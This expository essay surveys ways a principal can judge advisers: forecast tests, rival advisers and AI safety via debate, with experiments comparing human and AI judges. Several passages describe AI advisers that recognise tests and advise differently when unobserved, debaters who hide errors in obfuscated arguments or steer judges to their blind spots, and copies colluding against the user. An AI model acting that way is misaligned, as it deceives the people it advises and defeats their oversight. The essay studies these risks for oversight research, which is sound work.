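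*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) compares the probabilities that two advisers gave to what happened. For example, one adviser might forecast an 80% chance of rain every day and the other 50%. Each rainy day then multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each dry day multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the odds start even and 24 of 30 days are rainy, they end at more than 300 to 1. The paper shows that a test of this type can identify the informed expert to any desired precision within a fixed time, unless the ignorant adviser's forecasts are so close to the expert's that the difference hardly matters.

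Having an expert to compare against makes such a difference because it shows how much there was to know. Suppose somebody tosses a coin each night to decide whether the next day's chance of rain will be 90% or 10%. An ignorant forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and a record of his forecasts alone won't show that anyone could have done better. Comparing him with an expert who knows how the coin landed will soon show that he could have.

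If neither adviser is an expert, a principal who compares their forecasts learns only which is less bad. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. After 20 days, 10 of them rainy, the odds favour the first forecaster by about 18,000 to 1, although he is wrong too. The comparison also requires the advisers to give probabilities for the same events, and advisers who recommend different policies often don't.

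### A contract that some charlatans refuse

A principal could also offer terms that only a real expert would accept. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) prove that no contract can separate experts from charlatans if the two groups differ only in what they already believe. A charlatan might hold any opinion that an expert might hold, and two people with the same opinion will value the contract equally, so if every expert would accept it, every charlatan would too.

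The result changes if expertise is the ability to find things out. Suppose there are two theories about the king of France. Under one he has a 75% chance of keeping a treaty, and under the other a 75% chance of breaking it. An expert can spend 5 ducats on enquiries at the French court, which point to the correct theory 75% of the time. A charlatan has no contacts there. The prince offers 45 ducats to an adviser who will name the less likely outcome and pay 100 ducats if it happens. These sums are invented, but they satisfy the conditions of Whitmeyer and Zhang's theorem.

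A charlatan who thinks the two theories equally likely expects to gain 45 − 50 = −5 ducats, so he refuses. An expert with the same opinion can reduce his chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8 by making enquiries, so he expects to gain 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 ducats and accepts.

However, a charlatan who is convinced that the king will keep the treaty thinks he has only a 25% chance of paying, so he expects to gain 20 ducats on average. The contract deters a charlatan who knows he is unsure, but not one who is confidently wrong. The prince also needs to know roughly how much the enquiries help and cost, and the penalty must be large enough to make them worthwhile. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter all charlatans. Their proof assumes that advisers care only about their average payoff, so it may not apply to a cautious expert who fears losing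 60 ducats, including the cost of his enquiries.

### A false theory that does no harm

The principal may not need to identify charlatans. In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya consider a decision-maker who already has a theory of her own and hears a new one. They construct a test that a true theory is guaranteed to pass and that a false theory can pass only if adopting it in place of her own would not substantially harm her.

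This guarantee against harm comes close to what Machiavelli's prince needs, since he fears ruin more than embarrassment. But it requires him to have a theory of his own, which Goldman's novice lacks. It also doesn't ensure that he benefits. If a flatterer repeats the prince's own theory back to him, adopting it changes nothing, so the guarantee gives no reason to expect the test to catch the flatterer. Echenique and Shmaya also find that if many people with different initial theories apply such tests, some versions lead them collectively to reject most theories, true or false, though other versions avoid this.

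The test in Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009) also relies on the principal's own beliefs. Given those beliefs, it is very likely to tell informed experts from ignorant ones. It wrongly rejects only experts who know something she would soon have learned from the results anyway, so she loses relatively little by dismissing them.

### Advice that nobody followed

All of these forecasters predict events that everyone will observe, but nobody observes the results of advice that the principal rejects. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks what we can learn from a record in that case. The main example is a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. One of them knows everything the other knows and more, and the public wants to find out which. The public sees what the government chose and what the opposition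 recommended, but only the result of the government's choice.

Even if the government and the opposition both honestly back the option they think best, the public may never be able to tell that they do. Suppose the government must accept or reject each of a series of projects. A rejected project yields 2, while an accepted one yields 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so a project is worth accepting if its chance of success is above one half. In a third of cases, both sides want to reject the project. In another third, the government rejects a project that the opposition supports. In the remaining third, both want to accept the project, and four out of five of these projects succeed.

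This record has two explanations. If the opposition is better informed, the disputed projects could have had an 80% chance of success, and the government was wrong to reject them. If the government is better informed, the projects could have had a 40% chance, and it was right to reject them. Nobody ever tries a disputed project, so the record would be the same either way, however long it runs.

Babichenko then assumes that each side cares only about winning the public's test. He focuses on *scoring tests*, which award points for each decision by a fixed rule and compare the averages. The public can now succeed, provided that the two sides announce their choices simultaneously. The rule for two options gives the government points equal to the result if its choice matches the opposition's recommendation, and subtracts that many if it doesn't. The government wins ties.

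Suppose, for example, that one option yields 9 and the other 1, each is equally likely to be the better one, and only the opposition knows which it is. The government can do no better than toss a coin. The opposition should recommend the *worse* option. If the government chooses the better one, the two sides differ and the government loses 9 points. If it chooses the worse one, they match and it gains 1. The government averages −4 points per decision, and the public correctly concludes that the opposition knows more. If the government is the better-informed side, it can always keep its average at or above zero, so it wins.

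The public thus discovers who has the better information by rewarding the opposition for bad advice. The government's decisions also get worse. Suppose everyone knows that option A yields 9 and option B yields 1. If the government always chose A, the opposition would always recommend B and the government would lose 9 points every time. To protect its score, the government has to choose A only one time in ten. The public then receives an average of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 instead of 9.

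Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can also guarantee more than half of the welfare the government could have achieved with its information. The government could guarantee half by ignoring all its information and tossing a coin.

In politics, the opposition usually responds after the government has decided. When one side can see the other's choice first, no scoring test can, in general, identify the better-informed side. One does work for projects like those above, where everyone knows what rejection yields, if the adviser speaks first, as a prince's counsellor normally does. The public ignores rejected projects and judges the adviser by whether the accepted ones bear out his recommendations. But this rule can reward a government for accepting a recommended project it knows will fail, because everyone then sees the failure. If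 the government moves first, this test fails too, because an opposition that knows a rejected project would have succeeded cannot prove it.

Changing the arrangement can remove these difficulties. If the two sides take turns in government, the public can compare their results. It can also use a test other than a scoring test, judging who is better informed only on decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and rewarding good results on all the others. Only 100 of the first 10,000 decisions would then go toward the contest, but the public would wait a long time for a verdict.

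The most practical remedy is to ask both sides to forecast the result of whichever option the government takes. The public can check these forecasts, and the better-informed side will make smaller squared errors on average. A counsellor whose advice against the French alliance was rejected should therefore still have to state on the record how he expects it to go. Babichenko remarks that astute politicians often prefer to talk about what would have happened under policies nobody tried.

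His model makes the public's task easier in one respect, because one side knows everything the other knows. In practice, each of two advisers usually knows something the other doesn't, and the one who forecasts better on average may still be wrong on a particular question.

### Advisers who know when they are being tested

The negative theorems about forecasts show that an ignorant adviser *could* pass a test, but to do so he has to know the test, want to pass it, and be able to work out how to randomise his forecasts. For calibration this takes a few lines of arithmetic, but for other tests the minimax theorem may prove that a strategy exists without giving a practical way to find it. An honest but incompetent adviser will not use such a strategy, so an ordinary track record can still show that he is incompetent.

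An AI adviser could meet these conditions more easily than a human one, since it can calculate quickly and may have read about the tests that people use. It may also be able to pass more simply, by recognising when it is being tested. The theorems apply when every forecast counts towards the verdict, so the adviser has to maintain a good record across all of them. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their models showed signs of recognising when they were being evaluated. An adviser that can tell a test from a real decision does not need to randomise, because it can give its best advice in the test and different advice when it expects nobody to check.

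A model that learned in training to please a grader would have an incentive to behave differently when it recognises a test. Recognising a test does not prove that it does so, and a well-meaning adviser might notice tests too. But the principal could not rule out a difference with a longer test, because 10,000 good answers to questions that the model recognises as tests are evidence only about how it answers such questions.

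The principal can judge an adviser more reliably by scoring its advice on real decisions, as Han Fei's ruler did, or by making his tests indistinguishable from real decisions. Neither method covers decisions whose results he will never see. If the adviser can recognise those decisions, it can give bad advice on them and still keep a perfect record.

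## How questioning rival advisers could inform a weaker judge

A principal who will never learn how a piece of advice turned out can still let somebody attack it before he decides. This third reply to Machiavelli rejects step 6, the claim that questioning advisers against each other will not reveal the best proposal. Machiavelli thought a council would only confuse an unwise prince, because each counsellor would think of his own interest. The reply is that a counsellor who wants his rival to lose has a reason to look for mistakes the prince would never find alone.

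### Following an argument and judging the arguer

Goldman distinguishes two ways in which a novice can learn from a dispute between experts. If he can see that an expert's premises are true and support the conclusion, he has *direct* justification for believing it. This is rare, because most of the premises are beyond his knowledge. He may also get *indirect* justification by asking what best explains how well each expert argues. Suppose one counsellor answers everything his rival says about the French treasury, while the rival leaves most of the first man's points unanswered. Goldman calls this kind of advantage *dialectical superiority*. A Venetian senator can't tell whether the answers are correct, but he can infer that the first man probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

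Goldman does not mean skill in debating. Quick, smooth replies may show that an expert has already considered the objections, but a well-coached witness can give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that an expert's manner is an especially bad guide where people pay experts well to seem convincing.

Another difficulty is that an adviser can always say something in reply. Failing to answer a point is a sign of ignorance only if a bad answer would have hurt the adviser more than silence. This requires a rival who wants to expose bad answers and a novice who can recognise when one has been exposed. Economists have mostly studied the rival's incentives, while computer scientists have mostly studied the novice's ability to recognise the exposure.

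### Rivals who can prove what they say

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assume that advisers know the facts and can prove them. An adviser may leave facts out but cannot get away with a false statement. They also assume that the advisers' interests conflict enough that, whenever the principal is about to make a wrong decision, at least one adviser would prefer the decision the principal would make if he knew everything.

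Under these assumptions the principal always makes the right decision. If he were about to make a wrong one, the adviser who preferred the right one could prove all the facts and change his mind. Suppose the French envoy wants Venice to join the alliance and the Milanese envoy wants it to stay out. The envoy who opposes the mistaken choice will prove to the senator that it is a mistake. The senator doesn't need to be suspicious, or to know beforehand which facts matter.

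A principal with only one adviser would need to know what the adviser could prove and be shrewd enough to draw conclusions from what the adviser leaves out. For example, a buyer who knows that a seller could have proved the roof was sound can treat silence about the roof as bad news. Milgrom and Roberts show that a sufficiently sophisticated principal can get all of one interested adviser's information this way. Competition between opposed advisers can make up for some of the shrewdness that Machiavelli's unwise prince lacks.

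The weak point is the assumption that advisers can prove their claims to the judge. The French envoy can produce a signed treaty, but he can't prove what the king intends to do with it. And a senator who knows no finance can't use a proof that only a financier could follow.

### Rivals who can only talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker offers no proof and faces no penalty for lying. Suppose Venice may need an army of anything from 0 to 100 companies, with every size equally likely, and its general always wants 10 more than it needs. If the doge, the head of the Venetian state, believed the general's figure, the general would add 10. In the standard model of a single adviser, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the most the general can credibly tell the doge is whether the need is below or above 30. The doge then raises 15 companies or 65, the middle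 of each range. If the need is exactly 30, the general wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the need is lower, he prefers 15, and if it is higher, he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, add a second adviser, who also knows the true need and speaks after hearing the first. The principal knows both advisers' biases. If both want too large an army, the principal might as well consult only the less biased one. If one wants too many companies and the other too few, consulting both is better than consulting either alone, unless their biases are extreme, because each has a reason to correct the other's exaggerations. If each speaks only once, the principal still cannot always learn the exact need, because the second adviser can exaggerate too. Full honesty becomes possible if the first may then rebut the second.

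Marco Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that even strongly biased advisers can reveal everything when a decision has more than one part. Suppose the doge of Venice has to fix the size of both the army and the fleet. The general wants each to be 10 units larger than Venice needs. He would lie about their total but not about the difference, because adding 10 to both leaves the difference unchanged. A landowner on the mainland wants the army 10 units larger and the fleet 10 units smaller. He would lie about the difference but not about the total. So the doge asks the general only for the difference and the landowner only for the total. If the general says the army should be 20 units larger than the fleet, and the landowner says the total should be 100, the doge raises an army of 60 and a fleet of 40. Neither man could have done better by lying.

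Battaglini assumes that both advisers know the truth, that the principal knows their biases, and that the two biases do not lie along the same line. The result also requires that there be no limit on what might be needed. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed in 2008 that such a limit, for example a fixed budget, can make full honesty impossible.

The results of Krishna and Morgan and of Battaglini concern *equilibria*, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Cheap talk always has another equilibrium, in which the principal ignores his advisers and they say whatever they like. So these models show that honest advice can sustain itself once everyone expects it, but not how a principal could bring it about.

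Rival advisers are a good answer to Machiavelli's complaint that the prince cannot correct his counsellors' self-interest. He may not have to correct it if he can set one counsellor's interest against another's, but he does have to know what those interests are. A doge who knows nothing about war can guess that generals like large armies, but he is much less likely to know that a particular general receives a secret pension from France.

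### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debates between two AI systems to train them on questions too hard for humans to judge directly. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. After training, a user can take a system's answer without holding a debate.

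"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped earlier, the judge might have decided wrongly because he didn't know about the passport or the faster service. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

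Unlike opposing lawyers, who have to argue for their clients, the two debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth.

### One disputed step out of 100,000

Debate could let a judge settle a question with far less work than answering it would take. Suppose an adviser tells a doge the population of a state with 100,000 houses, which the doge could never count himself. The state has ten provinces, each province has ten towns, each town has ten parishes, each parish has ten streets, and each street has ten houses.

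The adviser gives the total and the ten provincial figures, and the doge checks that they add up. If the total is wrong, at least one provincial figure must be wrong too, so a critic who disputes the total names a province. The adviser gives figures for its ten towns, the critic names a town, and they continue through the parishes and streets until they disagree about one house. The doge goes there and counts. He has checked five additions, made one visit, and looked at 50 of the 111,110 figures below the total.

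If the adviser lied about the total, a critic who knows the true figures can always lead the doge to a false one. If the adviser told the truth, every path leads to a house with the number of people he stated, and the critic loses. If the doge had instead visited 1,000 houses at random and only one figure was false, he would have had a 1% chance of finding it. Irving and colleagues describe essentially the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large number, where the judge has to test only one number himself.

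### What the complexity result means

A question in NP asks whether there is a proof that a quick checker would accept. Debate adds an opponent. The question becomes whether Alice can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge agrees with her. In symbols, this is

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …),

where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and H is the judge's verdict on the question q after hearing the statements x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on.

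If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, formulas of this kind cover *PSPACE*, the class of all yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with *memory* that grows no faster than such a power, even if doing so would take longer than the age of the universe. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it includes much more. One question in PSPACE is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Go, if the number of moves is limited. A beginner who can't evaluate a master's move can still watch two masters play the game out and count the score.

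Irving and colleagues prove that for every question in PSPACE there is a quick judging procedure under which perfect debaters reach the right answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to read very little of the transcript, since the number of bits he must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though slow, never makes a mistake. It also requires a precise rule for judging, and nobody has written one for the question "Should Venice join France?" Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy for what human judges might achieve.

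They were unsure whether people could judge the last step of a real debate. In their example, two systems argue about one line of a proof thousands of pages long. A judge who has never heard of a "left adjoint" or a "forgetful functor" might still see that the line follows from three statements that both sides accept. But a debater might also slip in a line that looks logical but isn't.

Predictions are harder still to judge because they involve chance. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could describe a future in which every step is plausible but the whole is extremely unlikely. If an adviser's plan depends on ten events in a row, each with a 60% chance, a critic who may attack only one event will find none that is implausible. Yet the chance that all ten happen is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the critic needs to be able to challenge the sequence as a whole.

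### Errors that neither side can find

In the population example, the critic knew which figures were false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that critics often can't be expected to know where an argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano had run debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and had found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. For instance, if a debater used a word ambiguously and chose its meaning later, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater. The copy doesn't know how the argument continued, so it can't adapt its answer. But they had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*.

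Some long arguments contain an error that neither adviser can locate, although both know that the conclusion is false. Suppose a number of 600 digits is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest adviser claims that it is prime. He divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. His rival knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. Whichever range the rival picks, the dishonest adviser divides it again, and the dispute almost certainly ends at a claim that is true.

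Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, because the critic could explain why factoring is so hard. The physics arguments worried them more. A dishonest debater could repeatedly choose a subclaim that would probably be true if his answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After enough rounds, he either was defending something true or had collected so many false assumptions that he could derive almost anything from them, and nobody, including him, knew which assumptions were false.

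One adviser tells the judge that the argument is sound, and the other says that it must contain an error somewhere but can't point to it. The judge would hear the same exchange whether the argument was flawed or the critic was lying. If he believes such critics, no long argument can win, and if he doesn't, a dishonest adviser can win by making his argument long enough to hide the error.

According to Barnes and Christiano, an adviser who knows the answer may still be unable to find the error in an argument, because experts often know things through concepts and intuitions built up over many cases. The argument they would have to give a layperson may look nothing like the way they reached their conclusion, so their expertise may not help them find a flaw in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that an AI system's own reasoning may be short, while the version a human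 could check is too long for the system to write out.

### Making the critic estimate

One solution is to allow only arguments that the debaters can write out in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) adopts this restriction and proves that an honest debater can then win with limited computing power. But the restriction loses the main advantage of the population example, where nobody had to write down 100,000 figures.

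*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the critic's task. A *prover* divides its claim into subclaims, and the critic, now called the *estimator*, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a step that the human can judge.

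Suppose that all ten subclaims have to be true, that exactly one is false, and that neither side can tell which. The estimator says just that and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. On his figures, the main claim is certainly false. If the prover objects that one of the 90% figures is too low, she gains 0.1 if that subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so she can expect

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

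If the prover can't find the error either, she gains nothing from it. But if all ten subclaims are true and the estimator gives the same figures, an honest prover gains 0.1 whichever one she picks, so the estimator can no longer allege a hidden error without penalty. In the full protocol, the stakes rise each round, so an honest prover who catches a false estimate late in the debate recovers her earlier losses.

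The prover's gain becomes very small if her argument has very many steps that all have to be true. An estimator could then give every step a 99.999% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. A lower ρ is better. If ten subclaims all have to be true, ρ is 10. If a drug is said to work because two thirds of the studies favour it, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

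The number of debates needed to train the systems grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. With five levels and ρ = 10, as in the population example, this is 10⁵ = 100,000 debates, no better than checking houses at random. With ρ = 4, it is 4⁵ = 1,024.

Only honest arguments need to be stable. If an argument is unstable, a good estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but the estimator will also defeat an honest one. So a principal who relied on this method would reject some excellent advice that both advisers knew to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the debate protocol for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

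An honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, which excludes an expert who is sure of her conclusion but not of the steps a layperson would need. The guarantee holds only on average, so it gives the systems a reason to learn to answer correctly, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. The estimator may need more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ for q subclaims at each level. This term is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem by using a new definition of stability.

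### Judges who make the same mistake

In the prover-estimator protocol, the human's judgement of the last step counts as the truth. Suppose instead that the doge would judge 99.9% of the final steps correctly. He would still be wrong on 100 of the 100,000 steps, and an adviser who knows which ones can put his lie in one of them. The critic will lead the doge to that step, but the doge will misjudge it and decide for the liar.

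Systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and juries with diverse members might reduce the danger, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a theoretical paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026). They call the danger *judge hacking*. On this account, the judge needs to be reliable on the claims to which an adversary can lead him, and his average accuracy may be a poor guide to that.

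A jury helps a great deal if its members err independently. If each of seven members is wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 3% of the time. But if they are all wrong about the same 20% of questions, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time however many members the jury has, and a dishonest adviser would look for those questions.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, gives a formula for the cases in between. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ̄, the vote of K judges varies as much as the vote of K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ̄) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75 independent judges, and adding more can't raise that number above two. The best AI judges in the study shared most of their mistakes, and the best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

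### Rivals who share errors or interests

Advisers can also share errors. Suppose an adviser overlooks a serious flaw in 10% of his plans. If a critic independently overlooks 10% of such flaws, both miss the flaw in only 1% of plans. If the critic is a copy of the adviser and overlooks the same flaws, both miss it in 10% of plans, and the principal hears no objection to those flaws.

Irving and colleagues recommend debates between copies of one model because the two sides need to be about equally strong. A much stronger debater might tell lies that the other could not refute. But copies have the same blind spots. The principal could instead use two different models, which may have different blind spots but may also be unequal in ability.

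A copy of an adviser can sometimes be a useful critic. Goldman allows that a second expert's agreement is new evidence if he heard the first expert's reasons, thought of objections the first had never considered, and found answers to them. A copy told to attack a plan may notice something the original missed while writing it. But it can't point out a fact it has no means of knowing, such as one missing from the data both were trained on.

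Shared interests do more damage because they directly undermine the economic results. If both envoys want Venice to make the same mistake, neither will prove the facts that would prevent it. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second adviser with a bias in the same direction adds nothing, and Battaglini's method fails if both biases lie along one line.

Irving and colleagues try to prevent debaters from colluding by making one side's gain the other's loss. They considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but the judge has no separate test of honesty, so the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded. Strict rivalry prevents this only if the debaters have no goal beyond their own scores. Two copies of a model that shared the goal of getting the user to adopt a certain plan might hold back their best objections to it.

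Advisers can all tell the same lie even when they are really competing. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers AI advisers who mainly want the human to choose them but also slightly prefer him to be wrong. They speak in turn, each giving one of two possible answers after hearing the advisers before them. The human picks the answer with more supporters. If there is a tie, he picks the true answer, because it is slightly easier to support with evidence. He then chooses at random among the advisers who gave the answer he picked.

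With two advisers, both tell the truth. If the first lied, he would lose, because the second could tell the truth, win the tie and be the only candidate. With three advisers there can be no tie. If the first two disagree, the third can win with either answer and will choose the false one out of slight ill will. The second adviser therefore does better by lying, and so does the first, so all three lie. Sornwanee proves that in larger groups, under certain conditions, such advisers all tell the truth when their number is even and all lie when it is odd.

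If the advisers instead wish the human slightly well, but the true answer is slightly harder to support, the pattern reverses and an odd number of advisers is safe. The human in this model is naive because he never asks why an adviser chose the evidence he presents, but the prince of chapter 23 is naive in the same way. The human would need to know both how his advisers feel about him and which answer is easier to defend before he could tell whether to dismiss the third adviser.

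## Experiments in which weaker judges hear stronger debaters

The case for questioning rival advisers assumes that a judge can recognise a refutation. Researchers have tested this by asking people, or weaker AI models, to judge arguments between debaters who know more than the judge does. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

### Hidden texts and open chessboards

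Early experiments used questions about a long story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In one, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others obtained similar results with AI debaters. The judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

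These judges lacked a text, and a debater could supply the missing passage by quoting it. This is close to the situation Milgrom and Roberts described, in which advisers can prove what they say. Debate helped much less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In a 2024 study of this kind by Zachary Kenton and others, as summarised by Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could make a judge less accurate if the debaters were much stronger.

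Consultancy is also easy to outperform. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an AI judge agreed with the single adviser 72% of the time before it was trained, although the adviser was right only half the time.

Chess is a better test of competence because everyone sees the whole board. In late 2023, volunteers began a series of games called *Deception Chess*. In the first, a human played a computer program with help from three advisers, one honest and two deceptive, and only the advisers knew who was honest. *AI debate*, a related set of puzzles, aims to find out how easily someone with a better understanding can fool someone with less.

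The player is in much the same position as Machiavelli's unwise prince, except that most of his advisers want him to lose, so he cannot safely follow the majority. Unlike the judge of a single debate, he can see how an adviser's earlier moves worked out. But a deceptive adviser can recommend good moves until a bad one would decide the game. A few games between volunteers can illustrate such tactics but cannot show how often the tactics succeed.

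### Human judges and ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues ran the most informative recent experiment with human judges. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. They collected 507 judgments from people they recruited online, about half of whom started with a mistaken general belief about their topic.

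Each person chose the statement that seemed right, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended the statement it was assigned in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy group, each person questioned a single copy, which might be defending either statement.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
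| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-value, corrected for the number of comparisons, is roughly the probability of a result at least this strong if the procedure made no difference. The improvement after debate is therefore unlikely to be luck.

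Still, 57.6% is a modest score for a choice between two answers. The group began at 41.3%, so tossing coins would have gained them nearly nine of the sixteen points on average. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed, there would have been about a 9% chance of 53 or more being right. The result is good evidence that debate makes people give up false beliefs, but weaker evidence that they then choose the right answer more often than chance. The final scores after debate and consultancy also differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

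In the third row, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who learned from a debate that supersonic airliners had flown should also do better on a question about an accident involving one. Carro and colleagues think the benefit carried over, because the final score was almost the same as in the ordinary debate group. But a p-value of 1.0 is no real evidence that it did, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 67%.

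Voting produced the best scores, which the researchers calculated by regrouping judgments they had already collected. Weighting the votes by confidence makes sense, because people who felt sure after a debate were right more often. In the combined data, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A principal who decides alone can also use this pattern by acting only on debates that leave him confident. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups of people who talked after reading the debate.

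### AI judges in the same experiment

The same debates helped AI judges much less, across more than 75,000 judgments. Many of these judges already answered most questions correctly without debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. A judge that can already answer correctly has little to gain from debate, and a strong model arguing for the false answer may persuade it to switch.

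The researchers also instructed some judges to start from a mistaken view of the topic, though they could abandon it if the debate gave them good reason. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that keeps the mistaken view may only be following its instructions.

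Experiments with panels of AI judges showed that a jury can fail when its members make the same errors. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three. When three copies discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

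Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debater is moderate. That would fit the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too similar to the debaters, and Gemma, which may be too weak to evaluate their arguments. It fits the human judges less well, since they probably knew the least about these topics and still improved. But people and language models differ in many ways besides ability, and the experiment did not vary the gap directly.

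### A critic who may agree

In the experiments above, one debater always had to defend a falsehood. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the debaters say what they thought. One copy of a strong model solved a problem, and another copy, the critic, chose whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model from the same developer then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were programming tasks and logic puzzles about finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge saw the whole problem but not the correct answer. For comparison, judges also heard the solver defend its solution without a critic.

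The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 60% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375. The table gives debate's gains over consultancy in hundredths of a point. The last column shows how often the judge worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

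| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% → 53% |

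Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3, so the exact sizes of the gains depend on how the instructions are worded.

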